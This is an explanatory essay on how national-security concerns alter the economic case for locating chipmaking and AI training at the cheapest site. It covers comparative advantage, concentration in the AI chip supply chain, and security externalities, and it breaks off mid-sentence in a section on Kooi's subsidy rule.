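# Why national security changes the economic case for where chips are made and AI is trained

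## What is the economic case for producing wherever it is cheapest?

International trade theory is the branch of economics that studies which countries make which goods and what each country gains by buying from the others. Its main practical advice is to let production go wherever it costs least and trade for the rest. Most economists have accepted that advice for cloth, steel and cars, but governments have come to doubt it for two newer products, advanced computer chips and compute. Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. In *The Risks and Rewards from International Supply Chains*, the historian Christopher Miller (2026) estimates that a single company in Taiwan, an island that China claims, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The United States passed a law in 2022 to subsidise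 chipmaking at home. Whether such policies make sense depends partly on how strong the original advice is and when it holds.

### Comparative advantage

Adam Smith argued in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a country, like a prudent household, should not make what it can buy for less. A tailor buys shoes from a shoemaker instead of making them, and the shoemaker buys clothes from a tailor. Smith noted that Scotland could make good wine under glass at about thirty times the cost of importing it, and thought it would be absurd to ban foreign wine to encourage Scottish winemaking. He considered paying a thirtieth more, or even a three-hundredth more, the same mistake on a smaller scale. In his view, the argument held whether a country owed its low costs to nature or to acquired skill. Chipmaking depends almost wholly on acquired skill, so by this reasoning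 a country that lacks the skill should buy from one that has it.

The harder case is a country whose neighbour is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo addressed it in 1817, in a chapter available on Econlib as *On Foreign Trade*. In his example, England and Portugal make cloth and wine, and the only input is labour, which he measures in workers employed for a year.

| | England | Portugal |
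|---|---|---|
| Workers needed for one unit of cloth | 100 | 90 |
| Workers needed for one unit of wine | 120 | 80 |
| Cloth given up to make one unit of wine | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Wine given up to make one unit of cloth | 0.83 | 1.13 |

Portugal needs fewer workers for either good. But a worker who is making wine cannot also make cloth, so the real cost of wine is the cloth a country gives up for it. A unit of wine costs 1.2 units of cloth in England (120 divided by 100) and 0.89 in Portugal (80 divided by 90), so wine is cheaper to make in Portugal. The same calculation for cloth shows that it is cheaper to make in England. Economists say that England has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make cloth than its trading partner does.

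If England has 220 workers and Portugal has 170, each country has just enough labour to make one unit each of cloth and wine. Without trade, they have two units of cloth and two of wine between them. If each specialises, England makes 2.2 units of cloth and Portugal makes 2.125 units of wine, which is more of both goods from the same labour. If they then swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England ends up with 1.2 units of cloth and 1 of wine, and Portugal with 1 of cloth and 1.125 of wine, so both are better off than without trade. Any price for wine between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth leaves both countries ahead, though near the top of that range Portugal takes almost all of the gain.

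Firms compare prices in money rather than doing this sum, but Ricardo explained why prices lead them to the same answer. If Portuguese merchants could undersell English ones in both goods, gold would flow from England to Portugal. Prices would then fall in England and rise in Portugal until English cloth was cheaper than Portuguese cloth. Today, most of this adjustment happens through wages and exchange rates.

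Ricardo also assumed that capital stays at home. If English owners could move their money and workers freely, he wrote, they would profit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, and consumers in both countries would gain too. He thought attachment to home and distrust of foreign governments would hold owners back, and he was glad of it. Chip companies and data-centre builders have little of this reluctance. They can build in almost any country that allows it, so a place with low enough costs can attract most of an industry's global production.

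*Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) makes the case for trade by treating it as a technology. A country can get an electric car by building one, or by exporting something else and importing the car, and having an extra method cannot hurt people who always pick the best one. A tariff, which is a tax on imports, wastes part of that gain. Suppose an imported car costs $30,000 and a $6,000 tariff raises its price to $36,000. A domestic firm that needs $34,000 to build the same car can now sell it, which wastes $4,000 compared with importing it. A buyer who would have paid $33,000 now goes without a car that the country could have imported for $30,000.

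Some people lose from freer trade. According to Econlib's encyclopedia article on tariffs, Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson showed in 1941 that, in a simple economy with skilled and unskilled workers, a tariff raises the real wage of one group and lowers that of the other. Freer trade has the opposite effect on each group, so one still loses. The economic case for freer trade is that the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not anyone compensates the losers.

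### Scale, learning and clustering

In Ricardo's example, each unit of English cloth takes 100 workers, however many units the country makes. But in many real industries, the cost per unit falls as output grows. This strengthens both the case for specialising and the incentive to concentrate production at a few very large sites.

Adam Smith opened The Wealth of Nations with the division of labour, which he credited with most of the improvement in what workers can produce. A large operation can divide its work more finely than a small one and spread its fixed costs over more output. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build and each unit costs a further $1,000 to make. If the plant makes five million units, the average cost is $3,000. If two such plants in different countries split the same output, the average rises to $5,000. Building a second plant for security is therefore expensive in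 an industry with high fixed costs, even when wages, land and skill are identical in both countries.

Experience also lowers costs, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose each doubling of a firm's total past output cuts its unit cost by a fifth. A firm that has made eight times as much as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Costinot and Werning cite published estimates of learning effects in semiconductors and electric vehicles.

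Learning complicates the advice to buy from the cheapest site, because costs fall with experience and that site may be cheapest only because it started first. The "infant industry" argument is that temporary protection can give a newcomer time to lower its costs in the same way. Smith granted that protection might bring a manufacture to a country sooner, but it would lower the country's income in the meantime, leaving less to save as capital for all its other industries. Econlib makes the more practical objection that policymakers can hardly tell in advance which infant industries will become competitive, and many stay protected without ever doing so.

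Firms in the same industry benefit from being close together. Suppliers, repair engineers and experienced staff gather around them, so each new firm finds these already in place. The Hoover Institution's *Industrial Policy for National Security* (2026), a slide presentation, describes manufacturing as an ecosystem of materials, tools, component suppliers and production know-how. It warns that a country that stops making a product soon loses the ability to adapt or fix it. Miller thinks a country that falls behind in one advanced field often struggles in related ones too. Anyone who wants to bring such an industry home therefore has to replace the suppliers and skilled workers as well as the factories.

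### What there is to locate

A fab is a factory that makes chips by building circuits, layer by layer, on polished discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch part of the film away. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over about three months, and a speck of dust or a tiny misalignment can ruin the chips on it. Profit depends heavily on the yield, the share of chips that work, and engineers raise it mostly by running the process and correcting what goes wrong. A fab for leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced process in volume production at the time, costs tens of billions of dollars. The machinery loses value fast, so owners run it day and night. Many of these fabs belong to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies and can fill one huge plant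 with orders from many customers. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, so the plant can be an ocean away from their buyers.

Training an AI model is also a kind of production. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. For the largest models, a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, working together for weeks or months, with enough electricity and cooling for all of them. Developers prefer to keep the chips on one site or a few closely linked ones because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The finished model is a file that the developer can copy to the other side of the world in hours, so the training site can be far from the users. Builders of training sites look first for plentiful power and a quick permit, whereas fab owners look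 for experienced engineers and suppliers.

### What the advice takes for granted

For both kinds of plant, the advice to choose the cheapest site depends on four assumptions.

- Trade continues. A country that has given up making cloth must be able to buy cloth next year as well, and the year after.
- Contracts hold. Smith noticed that merchants prefer to trade at home when profits are about equal, partly because they know the laws under which they would seek redress if somebody cheated them.
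- Prices reflect all costs. Otherwise the site with the lowest price may not be the one with the lowest cost.
- No government uses trade as a weapon.

In *Supply Chains, National Security, and the Limits of Industrial Policy*, Joshua Rauh (2026) accepts the theory of free trade but argues that its assumptions do not fit present conditions. His evidence is China's dominance in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. He says Chinese producers gained it through state subsidies and below-cost prices that drove Western firms out. If so, buyers who chose Chinese suppliers for their low prices were responding to subsidies, not necessarily to lower production costs.

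Unintended supply interruptions vary in how much harm they do. Miller thinks supply chains did rather well in the Covid-19 pandemic, when shortages of most goods lasted only a couple of weeks. Chips for cars were an exception. Although the world's chipmakers produced more chips in each year of the pandemic, carmakers left unfinished vehicles standing for months because they could not swap one type of chip for another.

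Explaining the assumption about prices requires two terms, externality and public good. Suppose keeping a lamp lit all night over a front door costs the householder £60 a year. The householder values the light at £40, and five neighbours who walk home past the door would each value it at £10. The street would get £90 of benefit for £60, but the lamp stays off because the householder considers only the £40. The neighbours' £50 is an externality, an effect on other people that prices do not make the decision-maker take into account. The lit pavement is also a public good, because one walker's use of it leaves no less for the next and the householder cannot exclude those who have not paid. The neighbours could share the cost, but each of them does best if the others pay.

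Externalities can also do harm, as smoke does. The standard remedy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax or subsidy equal to the effect that the decision-maker ignores. A £50 subsidy would get the householder to light the lamp. National defence is the textbook example of a public good, and Costinot and Werning apply Pigou's reasoning to national security as they do to pollution. A chip company is in the householder's position if its choice of site makes a whole country easier or harder to cut off.

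### The exception for defence

Economists have made an exception for defence from the start. Adam Smith named two cases in which a country would generally do well to burden foreign goods, and the first was when an industry was necessary for its defence. His example was the Navigation Act, a seventeenth-century English law that hurt the Dutch, who were then Europe's main shippers. The Act barred foreign ships from trading along the British coast and with British colonies. Many bulky imports could arrive only in British ships with crews at least three-quarters British, or in ships of the country that had produced the goods. Britain's safety depended on how many sailors and ships it had, and the Act helped to maintain their numbers.

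Smith acknowledged that the Navigation Act would cost Britain money. Foreigners who could not come to sell could not always afford to come and buy, so Britain would pay more for its imports and get less for its exports. He accepted the loss because defence is "of much more importance than opulence", and he judged the Act to be perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations. A merchant who hired a cheaper Dutch ship saved on freight and had no reason to consider that the navy would have fewer British sailors to recruit in the next war. Economists now call this kind of effect an externality.

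Economists of the next generation disagreed over whether the exception covered food. In 1815 Parliament was debating the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. *The Malthus versus Ricardo 1815 Corn Laws Controversy* (Salvadori and Signorino, 2013) reconstructs the argument between the two leading economists of the day. Thomas Malthus had weighed both sides in 1814, but he came out for near self-sufficiency after France restricted its grain exports. He wrote that a country gains from specialising only if it can then trade what it has made, and that other countries can stop that trade. Ricardo answered that an export ban would hurt the seller too, because foreign farmers who had invested to feed Britain could not withdraw their capital from the land and would be left with a glut of unsold grain. A Britain that was always open to imports would also have many suppliers, so one enemy or one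 bad harvest would matter less. Even Napoleon, at his most hostile, had licensed grain exports to Britain.

This is a good answer for grain, but only if there are several sellers, they would lose heavily by refusing to sell, and the buyer can grow its own grain again before its food runs out. Chips meet at least two of these conditions less well. Miller points out that when a buyer loses one source of a raw material, the price rises and other mines expand, whereas a replacement for a particular chip may take too long to arrive. Ricardo also conceded that the dangers of dependence were partly a matter of opinion, while the gains from trade could be calculated, a difficulty that economists have faced ever since.

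Most later economists accepted the exception but distrusted nearly every use of it. A Cato Institute study of deindustrialisation quotes Milton and Rose Friedman, who thought the defence argument for protecting steel was more often an excuse than a valid reason, though they admitted it might occasionally justify keeping uneconomic plants open. One reason for this distrust is that the people who make the argument stand to gain from it. Miller remarks that any industry will say it is critical if asked. Smith himself complained that protected manufacturers had grown strong enough to intimidate the legislature.

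The danger to security may also be much smaller than it sounds. Charles Schultze, who had chaired President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, objected in 1983 that lobbyists talk as though an unprotected industry would vanish. For steel, he said, the real question was whether American mills met 80 per cent of the country's peacetime needs or 60 per cent, and he thought the difference irrelevant to security. David Henderson quotes him in a 2024 essay for the Hoover Institution, and adds that only about 3 per cent of American steel shipments go to defence and that Canada, Mexico and Brazil supplied 69 per cent of steel imports in 2023. The argument is persuasive for steel but much weaker where home production starts near zero.

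Henderson discusses one such case, rubber. Japan's conquests in the Second World War cut the United States off from 97 per cent of its natural rubber. A tariff would have been useless, since the American climate does not suit rubber trees. A large stockpile would have worked, but Jesse Jones, the official in charge, bought slowly in the hope of lower prices and cancelled the synthetic rubber programme in February 1941 to save money. By 1944 the country had almost run out. Henderson concludes that stockpiles work better than tariffs, and that governments seldom have the knowledge or the incentives to choose well. He is surely right about the tariff, but the episode is also a clear example of the danger that the exception is meant to address. Stockpiling also suits rubber better than leading-edge chips, which newer chips surpass within a few years.

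In *Rethinking Free Trade* (2026), Kim Ruhl, who served on the White House Council of Economic Advisers until February 2026, urges economists to reappraise comparative advantage without repudiating it, and warns against crude protectionism presented as security policy. In September 2025, for example, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on timber announced a 25 per cent tariff on kitchen cabinets, bathroom vanities and some upholstered furniture, under a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. One reason it gave was that the armed forces spend over $10 billion a year on construction. The rate on cabinets was due to double on 1 January 2026, but the White House delayed the increase for a year, citing productive talks with trading partners.

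## Why did advanced chipmaking end up in so few places?

Many countries can make kitchen cabinets, but far fewer can help make AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Several steps in making an accelerator can each be done by only one to three companies. Ricardo's reassurance to Malthus that a country open to imports will have many suppliers therefore applies poorly to accelerators.

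### From design to server

An accelerator starts as a design, and the largest designers are American. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply much of the rest. Estimates of market share are higher. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) puts a single firm's share of accelerators at about 86 per cent. Three companies sell 74 per cent of the specialised software that designers use to draw their circuits.

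A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest layers of a chip's design, because its shorter wavelength can draw thinner lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and builds light sources in California, so even a step with one supplier depends on several countries.

Most of the fabs that make AI processors belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC took 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. Those shares include cheap chips from old production lines. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, though its expansion in the United States began operating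 in 2025. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 report and predates TSMC's American output.

A processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. The lead can shrink quickly, but the share SK Hynix lost went to Samsung, which is also Korean.

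Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one accelerator, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of it at 90 per cent in 2025. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI estimates that packaging was the main limit on accelerator production from late 2024 to early 2025, when four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. Memory then became the scarcer of the two.

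TSMC's rivals are gaining some packaging work. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (August 2026) relayed reports that some orders were going to Intel's operations in Malaysia because customers had booked all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) still describes CoWoS as dominant.

In the last step, manufacturers build the accelerators into servers. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn do most of this work, but they have plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. Server assembly doesn't need a fab, so it is probably the easiest step to move.

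### How the leaders pulled away

Chip companies once designed their chips and made them in their own fabs. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered only manufacturing. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024), an economic study of foundries, explains why this appealed to designers. They did not have to pay for a fab, and they could hand over their plans without worrying that the manufacturer would compete with them. New design firms appeared, and as fabs grew more expensive, many older companies stopped building their own. Among makers of advanced processors, only Intel and Samsung still do both jobs. The result is the kind of specialisation that Ricardo recommended. Orders from American firms such as Apple and Nvidia now bring in about half of all foundry revenue, while the United States has less than a tenth of the capacity of specialist foundries.

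For a fab of a given size, equipment costs about 26 per cent more with each new generation of chips, so the cost doubles every three generations. Miao finds that equipment and its upkeep make up 84 per cent of a TSMC production line's lifetime operating costs, on average. Labour's share has fallen to 2.1 per cent for the "5-nanometre" generation. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations, though they no longer match any physical length.) Doubling staff pay on such a line would raise its operating costs by only about 2 per cent, so low factory wages explain little about why the fabs are in Taiwan.

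A company that can afford the machines still has to learn to make working chips with them. Suppose a finished wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large chips. At a yield of 40 per cent, 24 chips work and each costs about $830. At 80 per cent, 48 work and each costs about $420. So two fabs with identical machines can have very different costs. People in the industry told Miao that progress depends on better equipment and on precise control of the process, which takes experience. A foundry with more customers processes more wafers, so it has more mistakes to learn from.

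Chipmakers also almost always need experience with one generation of technology before they can move to the next. Miao tracked specialist foundries from 2003 and found that over 90 per cent of their upgrades moved up exactly one generation. Most of the exceptions involved mature technology. Taiwan's UMC and China's SMIC skipped generations nearer the frontier, but neither ever had more than about 5 per cent of the capacity in the generation it jumped to.

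Arriving late is expensive as well as difficult. The price of a new generation of chips drops quickly after launch, as other manufacturers enter and yields improve, but the cost of building capacity for it stays about the same. The first company to make the chips earns enough to pay for the next generation, while latecomers buy similar machines but sell at lower prices. Among the top foundries in Miao's data, only TSMC consistently makes an operating profit. Followers save on research by learning from the leader, and Miao estimates that they pay only 22 per cent of its unit research cost. Even so, by 2023 only TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC were still pursuing the leading edge.

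TSMC could still lose its lead. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did. But releasing a first product doesn't show that a company can make chips profitably in volume, and TSMC's revenue grew by 12 per cent in the following quarter.

### Why Taiwan and South Korea

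High fixed costs and learning explain why few companies survived, but they don't explain where those companies built. The United States and Europe's share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 80 per cent in 1990 to about 20 per cent in 2020. Miao attributes the shift to lower costs and stronger government incentives in East Asia.

Part of the cost advantage comes from the local cluster of suppliers and repair engineers. It is also easier to copy a new process to a nearby fab, with some of the same staff, than to one on another continent. In 2020, only 3 of TSMC's 12 fabs were outside Taiwan, and they had less than a tenth of its capacity and none of its leading-edge production. The company had told investors on its fourth-quarter 2010 earnings call that location was a minor consideration, since the industry took free trade for granted.

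Taiwan's government started its chipmaking cluster. In the 1970s a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the company to learn it. TSMC grew out of that laboratory. The government provided nearly half of TSMC's initial capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips contributed more than a quarter, along with technology.

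South Korea's government steered cheap credit towards heavy industry and electronics in the 1970s. Akimitsu cites research showing that the industries it targeted kept their gains for decades after the subsidies ended. Public money also helped other parts of the supply chain. American government laboratories, for example, did much of the early research behind EUV lithography.

Government support for chipmaking did not work everywhere. In a history of chip policy summarised by Miao, Goldberg and colleagues found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all caught up by protecting a young industry and importing technology on a large scale. China has supported chipmaking for decades with modest results, though its recent efforts look more promising. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that access to foreign technology may explain the difference. If so, the successful countries needed foreign companies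 willing to share their technology, as well as subsidies.

This history complicates the advice to buy from the cheapest site. Rauh complained that Chinese subsidies had distorted the price of rare earths. Taiwanese and Korean support did something similar for chips, but it also created producers who really are better at the job. Ricardo's arithmetic still holds for a buyer today, because that advantage is real, whoever paid for it. But Taiwan's advantage did not come from nature or the market alone. Miao's model puts the underlying cost of building capacity in the United States only 7.5 per cent above East Asia's, though other estimates of the gap are much larger. Governments cannot assume they could repeat Taiwan's success now, because Taiwan entered when the machines cost far less and the leading firms were willing to share what they knew.

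### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. In HBM, where the three suppliers had 57, 22 and 21 per cent in late 2025, the HHI is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90 per cent contributes 8,100 by itself. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers whose shares the sources do not list separately, but this makes little difference here because even a single rival with the other 10 per cent would add only 100.

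Dividing 10,000 by the concentration score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score, which is about 2.4 for memory and 1.2 for packaging. American competition authorities treat any market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Share of the largest supplier or suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest) | about 1,150 |
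| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (largest) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (only one) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that the AI supply chain is more concentrated closer to the physical inputs than it is among model companies. Competition authorities have mostly examined the model companies, even though users can choose among about a dozen of them. Merger law can do little about ASML or TSMC, because no American court can order a second company to start making EUV machines.

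The memory score is already out of date, because Counterpoint Research's market shares for the second quarter of 2026 lower it to about 3,900. A bigger problem is whether to count companies or countries. Akimitsu reports that the organisations developing frontier models score around 500 by company but over 5,500 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. In memory, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung together have 83 per cent of the HBM market, so grouping suppliers by home country raises the score from 3,900 to about 7,200. The country is usually the better unit for security, since a war in Korea could stop both companies at once.

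### Losing an input or paying more for it

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by raising the price or by refusing to sell. How much a price rise hurts depends on the input's share of the product's cost. Akimitsu writes this share as θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the amount used in each unit of the product and C is the unit's total cost. A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent.

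Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has a tiny θ. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium, so that θ is 0.001. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the chip costs $1,009. If nobody will sell gallium, the manufacturer cannot make the chip. Akimitsu argues that for inputs like this, losing the supply is much more dangerous than paying more for it. Gallium is also cheap to stockpile, because a year's supply costs very little compared with the chips that depend on it.

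The argument does not apply to every step. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025. A 50 per cent rise in its price would add over 30 per cent to the total component cost, so buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have reason to worry about price and supply.

### Minerals and the refinery

Akimitsu tests whether China's dominance in minerals is an accident of geology by calculating the HHI, by country, for reserves (ore that is profitable to extract at current prices), mining and refining.

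| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

In all four cases the score rises at each stage. China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves. Gallium, an even clearer case, occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers recover it while refining the ore into alumina. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and China produces 99 per cent of the supply. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Each decision made sense for the producer, but together they left the world with one main source.

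Akimitsu concludes that policy can reduce this kind of concentration because people created it. That seems right for gallium, which needs only extra equipment at existing refineries. It looks harder for rare earths, because new refineries take years to build and a dominant producer can cut its prices until the newcomer fails. Cobalt's concentration is partly natural, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the reserves.

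Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* found 30 raw inputs to chipmaking for which a single country supplied at least half of American imports, but no finished products for which this was true. Customs categories for finished chips are broad, though, and can group a cheap controller with a leading-edge processor, so the result does not mean that the United States has many sources of accelerators.

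### What the index leaves out

A chokepoint is a step that one firm or country controls and that buyers cannot quickly replace. The HHI measures how concentrated that control is, but not how hard the step is to replace. As Akimitsu acknowledges, a company with a large share may not be able to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Neither condition seems to hold for HBM now. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

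The score also depends on how the market is defined. HBM is a type of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Counterpoint Research's shares for all DRAM give an HHI of about 2,750, compared with 3,900 for HBM alone, partly because the Chinese company CXMT has a tenth of the wider market. The HBM market is the right one to consider for a buyer who needs accelerators this year, but the DRAM market may be more realistic over a decade, since other DRAM makers could learn to produce HBM.

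Some of the data are rough, especially for the less concentrated markets. Akimitsu's figure for model use may not represent the whole market because it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to different models. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity.

The HHI also does not measure how likely a supplier is to be cut off. EUV lithography scores higher than advanced packaging, but its supplier is in the Netherlands, a NATO member whose territory no neighbour claims. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs.

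## What does a company leave out when it picks the cheapest site?

A company that buys chips from Taiwan knows that the supply could stop, and it has good reason to count its own potential losses but no reason to count anyone else's. Its sourcing choice also affects a country's ability to withstand conflict or pressure. This effect is a national-security externality because nobody pays the firm for it. It includes the harm that a cut-off would do to other people. It can also include concessions that a government may make in negotiations because it fears a cut-off, even if the chips never stop coming.

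### Losses from a cut-off

Suppose a heat pump manufacturer needs one control chip per pump, and a domestic chip costs $30 more than the same chip from abroad. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a conflict cuts off the foreign supply. Each missing chip would then cost the manufacturer $300 in lost profit. It would cost everyone else $500 in total, because installers would have no work, other suppliers would lose orders and some households would spend the winter without heating.

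| Per chip | Manufacturer | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the foreign chip does not arrive | $300 | $800 |
| Expected loss, at a 5% chance | $15 | $40 |
| Extra cost of the home-made chip | $30 | $30 |
| Net gain from buying at home | –$15 | +$10 |

Buying at home would cost the manufacturer $30 to save $15, so it buys abroad. This is the right decision for its shareholders, but it leaves the country $10 worse off per chip.

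The two calculations lead to different choices only when the chance of a cut-off is between 3.75 and 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the manufacturer would switch to the home-made chip on its own. At 2 per cent, the country would not gain from the switch either, so the cheapest site is best for everyone, even though the manufacturer is still ignoring the $500.

Pigou's remedy here is a subsidy of $25, which is 5 per cent of the $500 that the manufacturer ignores. Buying at home would then be worth $40 to the manufacturer ($15 plus $25), enough to cover the extra $30. If the home-made chip cost $45 more, the manufacturer would still import, and rightly, because buying at home would save the country only $40. A government that pays whatever it takes to close the cost gap would end up supporting home-made chips even when their extra cost exceeds what they save the country.

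The $500 is much harder to estimate than the $30 because real supply chains have many tiers, and a stoppage at one firm can help its competitors as well as hurt its customers. General Motors has 856 direct suppliers, which have more than 18,000 suppliers of their own, and the computer makers Dell and Lenovo share 2,272 direct suppliers. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2024), in *Optimal Resilience in Multi-Tier Supply Chains*, cite these figures and model how much firms in such a network spend on protection. A firm can make its own plants harder to disrupt or pay to find and vet more suppliers.

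In this model, a firm that protects itself also benefits its customers, but it cannot charge them for the whole benefit. Suppose a part is worth $100 more to the customer than it costs to make, and the two firms split that gain equally. Flood defences that raise the supplier's chance of delivering by 10 percentage points are worth $10 to the pair but only $5 to the supplier, so it will not spend $7 on them. The customer could offer to contribute, but the supplier has many customers, and negotiating among all of them would be impractical.

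Grossman and colleagues find that the harm spreads much further down the chain, but also that a better-protected firm takes business from firms in other chains. If the government has already corrected the prices that firms charge one another, these wider gains and losses cancel, leaving only the benefit to the immediate customers. So anyone estimating the $500 has to subtract what rival manufacturers would gain.

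In the model, the best policy is sometimes to tax firms' spending on protection rather than subsidise it. Suppliers charge more than their costs, so customers buy too little from them, and an ideal government would subsidise those purchases. But the subsidies make it more profitable for a supplier to stay open, so a firm in the middle of the chain may spend too much on protecting itself. If subsidies for purchases are politically impossible, the government should subsidise protection instead. The subsidy should be larger for firms near the start of the chain, as long as buyers' bargaining power does not increase along it.

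The model covers a single closed economy in which no input is indispensable and no shock hits every firm in a country at once. It suits fires, floods and cyberattacks better than a war over Taiwan, which would violate all three conditions. In such a war, most of the heat-pump maker's rivals would be short of chips too, so their gains would offset little of the harm.

### Losses without a cut-off

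A threat can do harm even if nobody carries it out. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that war destroys so much that both sides usually have reason to make a deal instead. The terms depend on how badly each side would fare without a deal.

Kooi's theory has four premises. The first is that resilience, meaning how little a country loses when a conflict or disruption cuts off supplies, produces bargaining power. A country with less to lose will concede less to keep the peace, so its adversary has to moderate its demands. The second is that many economic decisions affect resilience, including where to build fabs. The third is that private firms make many of those decisions. The fourth is that there is a missing market for power, meaning that nobody pays a firm for the bargaining power it gives its country.

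Kooi illustrates the missing market with the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, partly because the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought Britain was not ready for war. If a British arms manufacturer had invested a little more in the preceding years, and Germany had therefore demanded slightly less, the firm would have earned the usual return on its machines but nothing for the better deal. It could not have sold its contribution to the government beforehand or charged the public afterwards. The same would be true if the two governments had been bargaining over ordinary goods, because the government rather than the firm would have decided who got them.

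American officials have noticed that shareholders are reluctant to give up profits for national security. Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who told American business in December 2023 that working with the government to defend national security "might make for a tough quarterly shareholder call". Raimondo thought it would be worth it in the long run. That may well be true for business as a whole, but each company does better if the others give up the profits instead.

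A numerical example shows how resilience affects a deal. Two governments are bargaining over a prize worth 100, which a conflict would split evenly. In a conflict, the home country would also lose 60 and its adversary 40, so the home country would end up with 50 minus 60, or –10. A deal avoids the combined loss of 100. If the two sides are equally strong bargainers, each ends up 50 better off than after a conflict, so the home country gets 40 of the prize.

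| | At the start | Home country builds fabs | Both countries build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country's loss in a conflict | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Adversary's loss in a conflict | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total loss that a deal avoids | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Home country's share of the prize | 40 | 50 | 40 |

If new fabs reduce the home country's losses from 60 to 40, its share of the prize rises from 40 to 50. There is no conflict in either case, and the country might have been able to import every chip the fabs make. It still gains 10 from having them, and their owners receive none of that gain.

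The last column shows a weakness in the argument. The adversary loses whatever the home country gains in the deal, and it can build too. If both build, the prize is divided exactly as it was at the start, and each has paid for expensive factories. Kooi deliberately takes the adversary's policies as given, in order to advise one government on its best move. In Quah's model of industrial policy under rivalry, which includes the adversary's response, two great powers can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each acts sensibly by itself but both do worse. The home country still has a reason to build, because its share would fall to 30 if only the adversary did.

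### Kooi's subsidy rule

Kooi turns the bargaining argument into a goal for the government, which should choose investments to maximise

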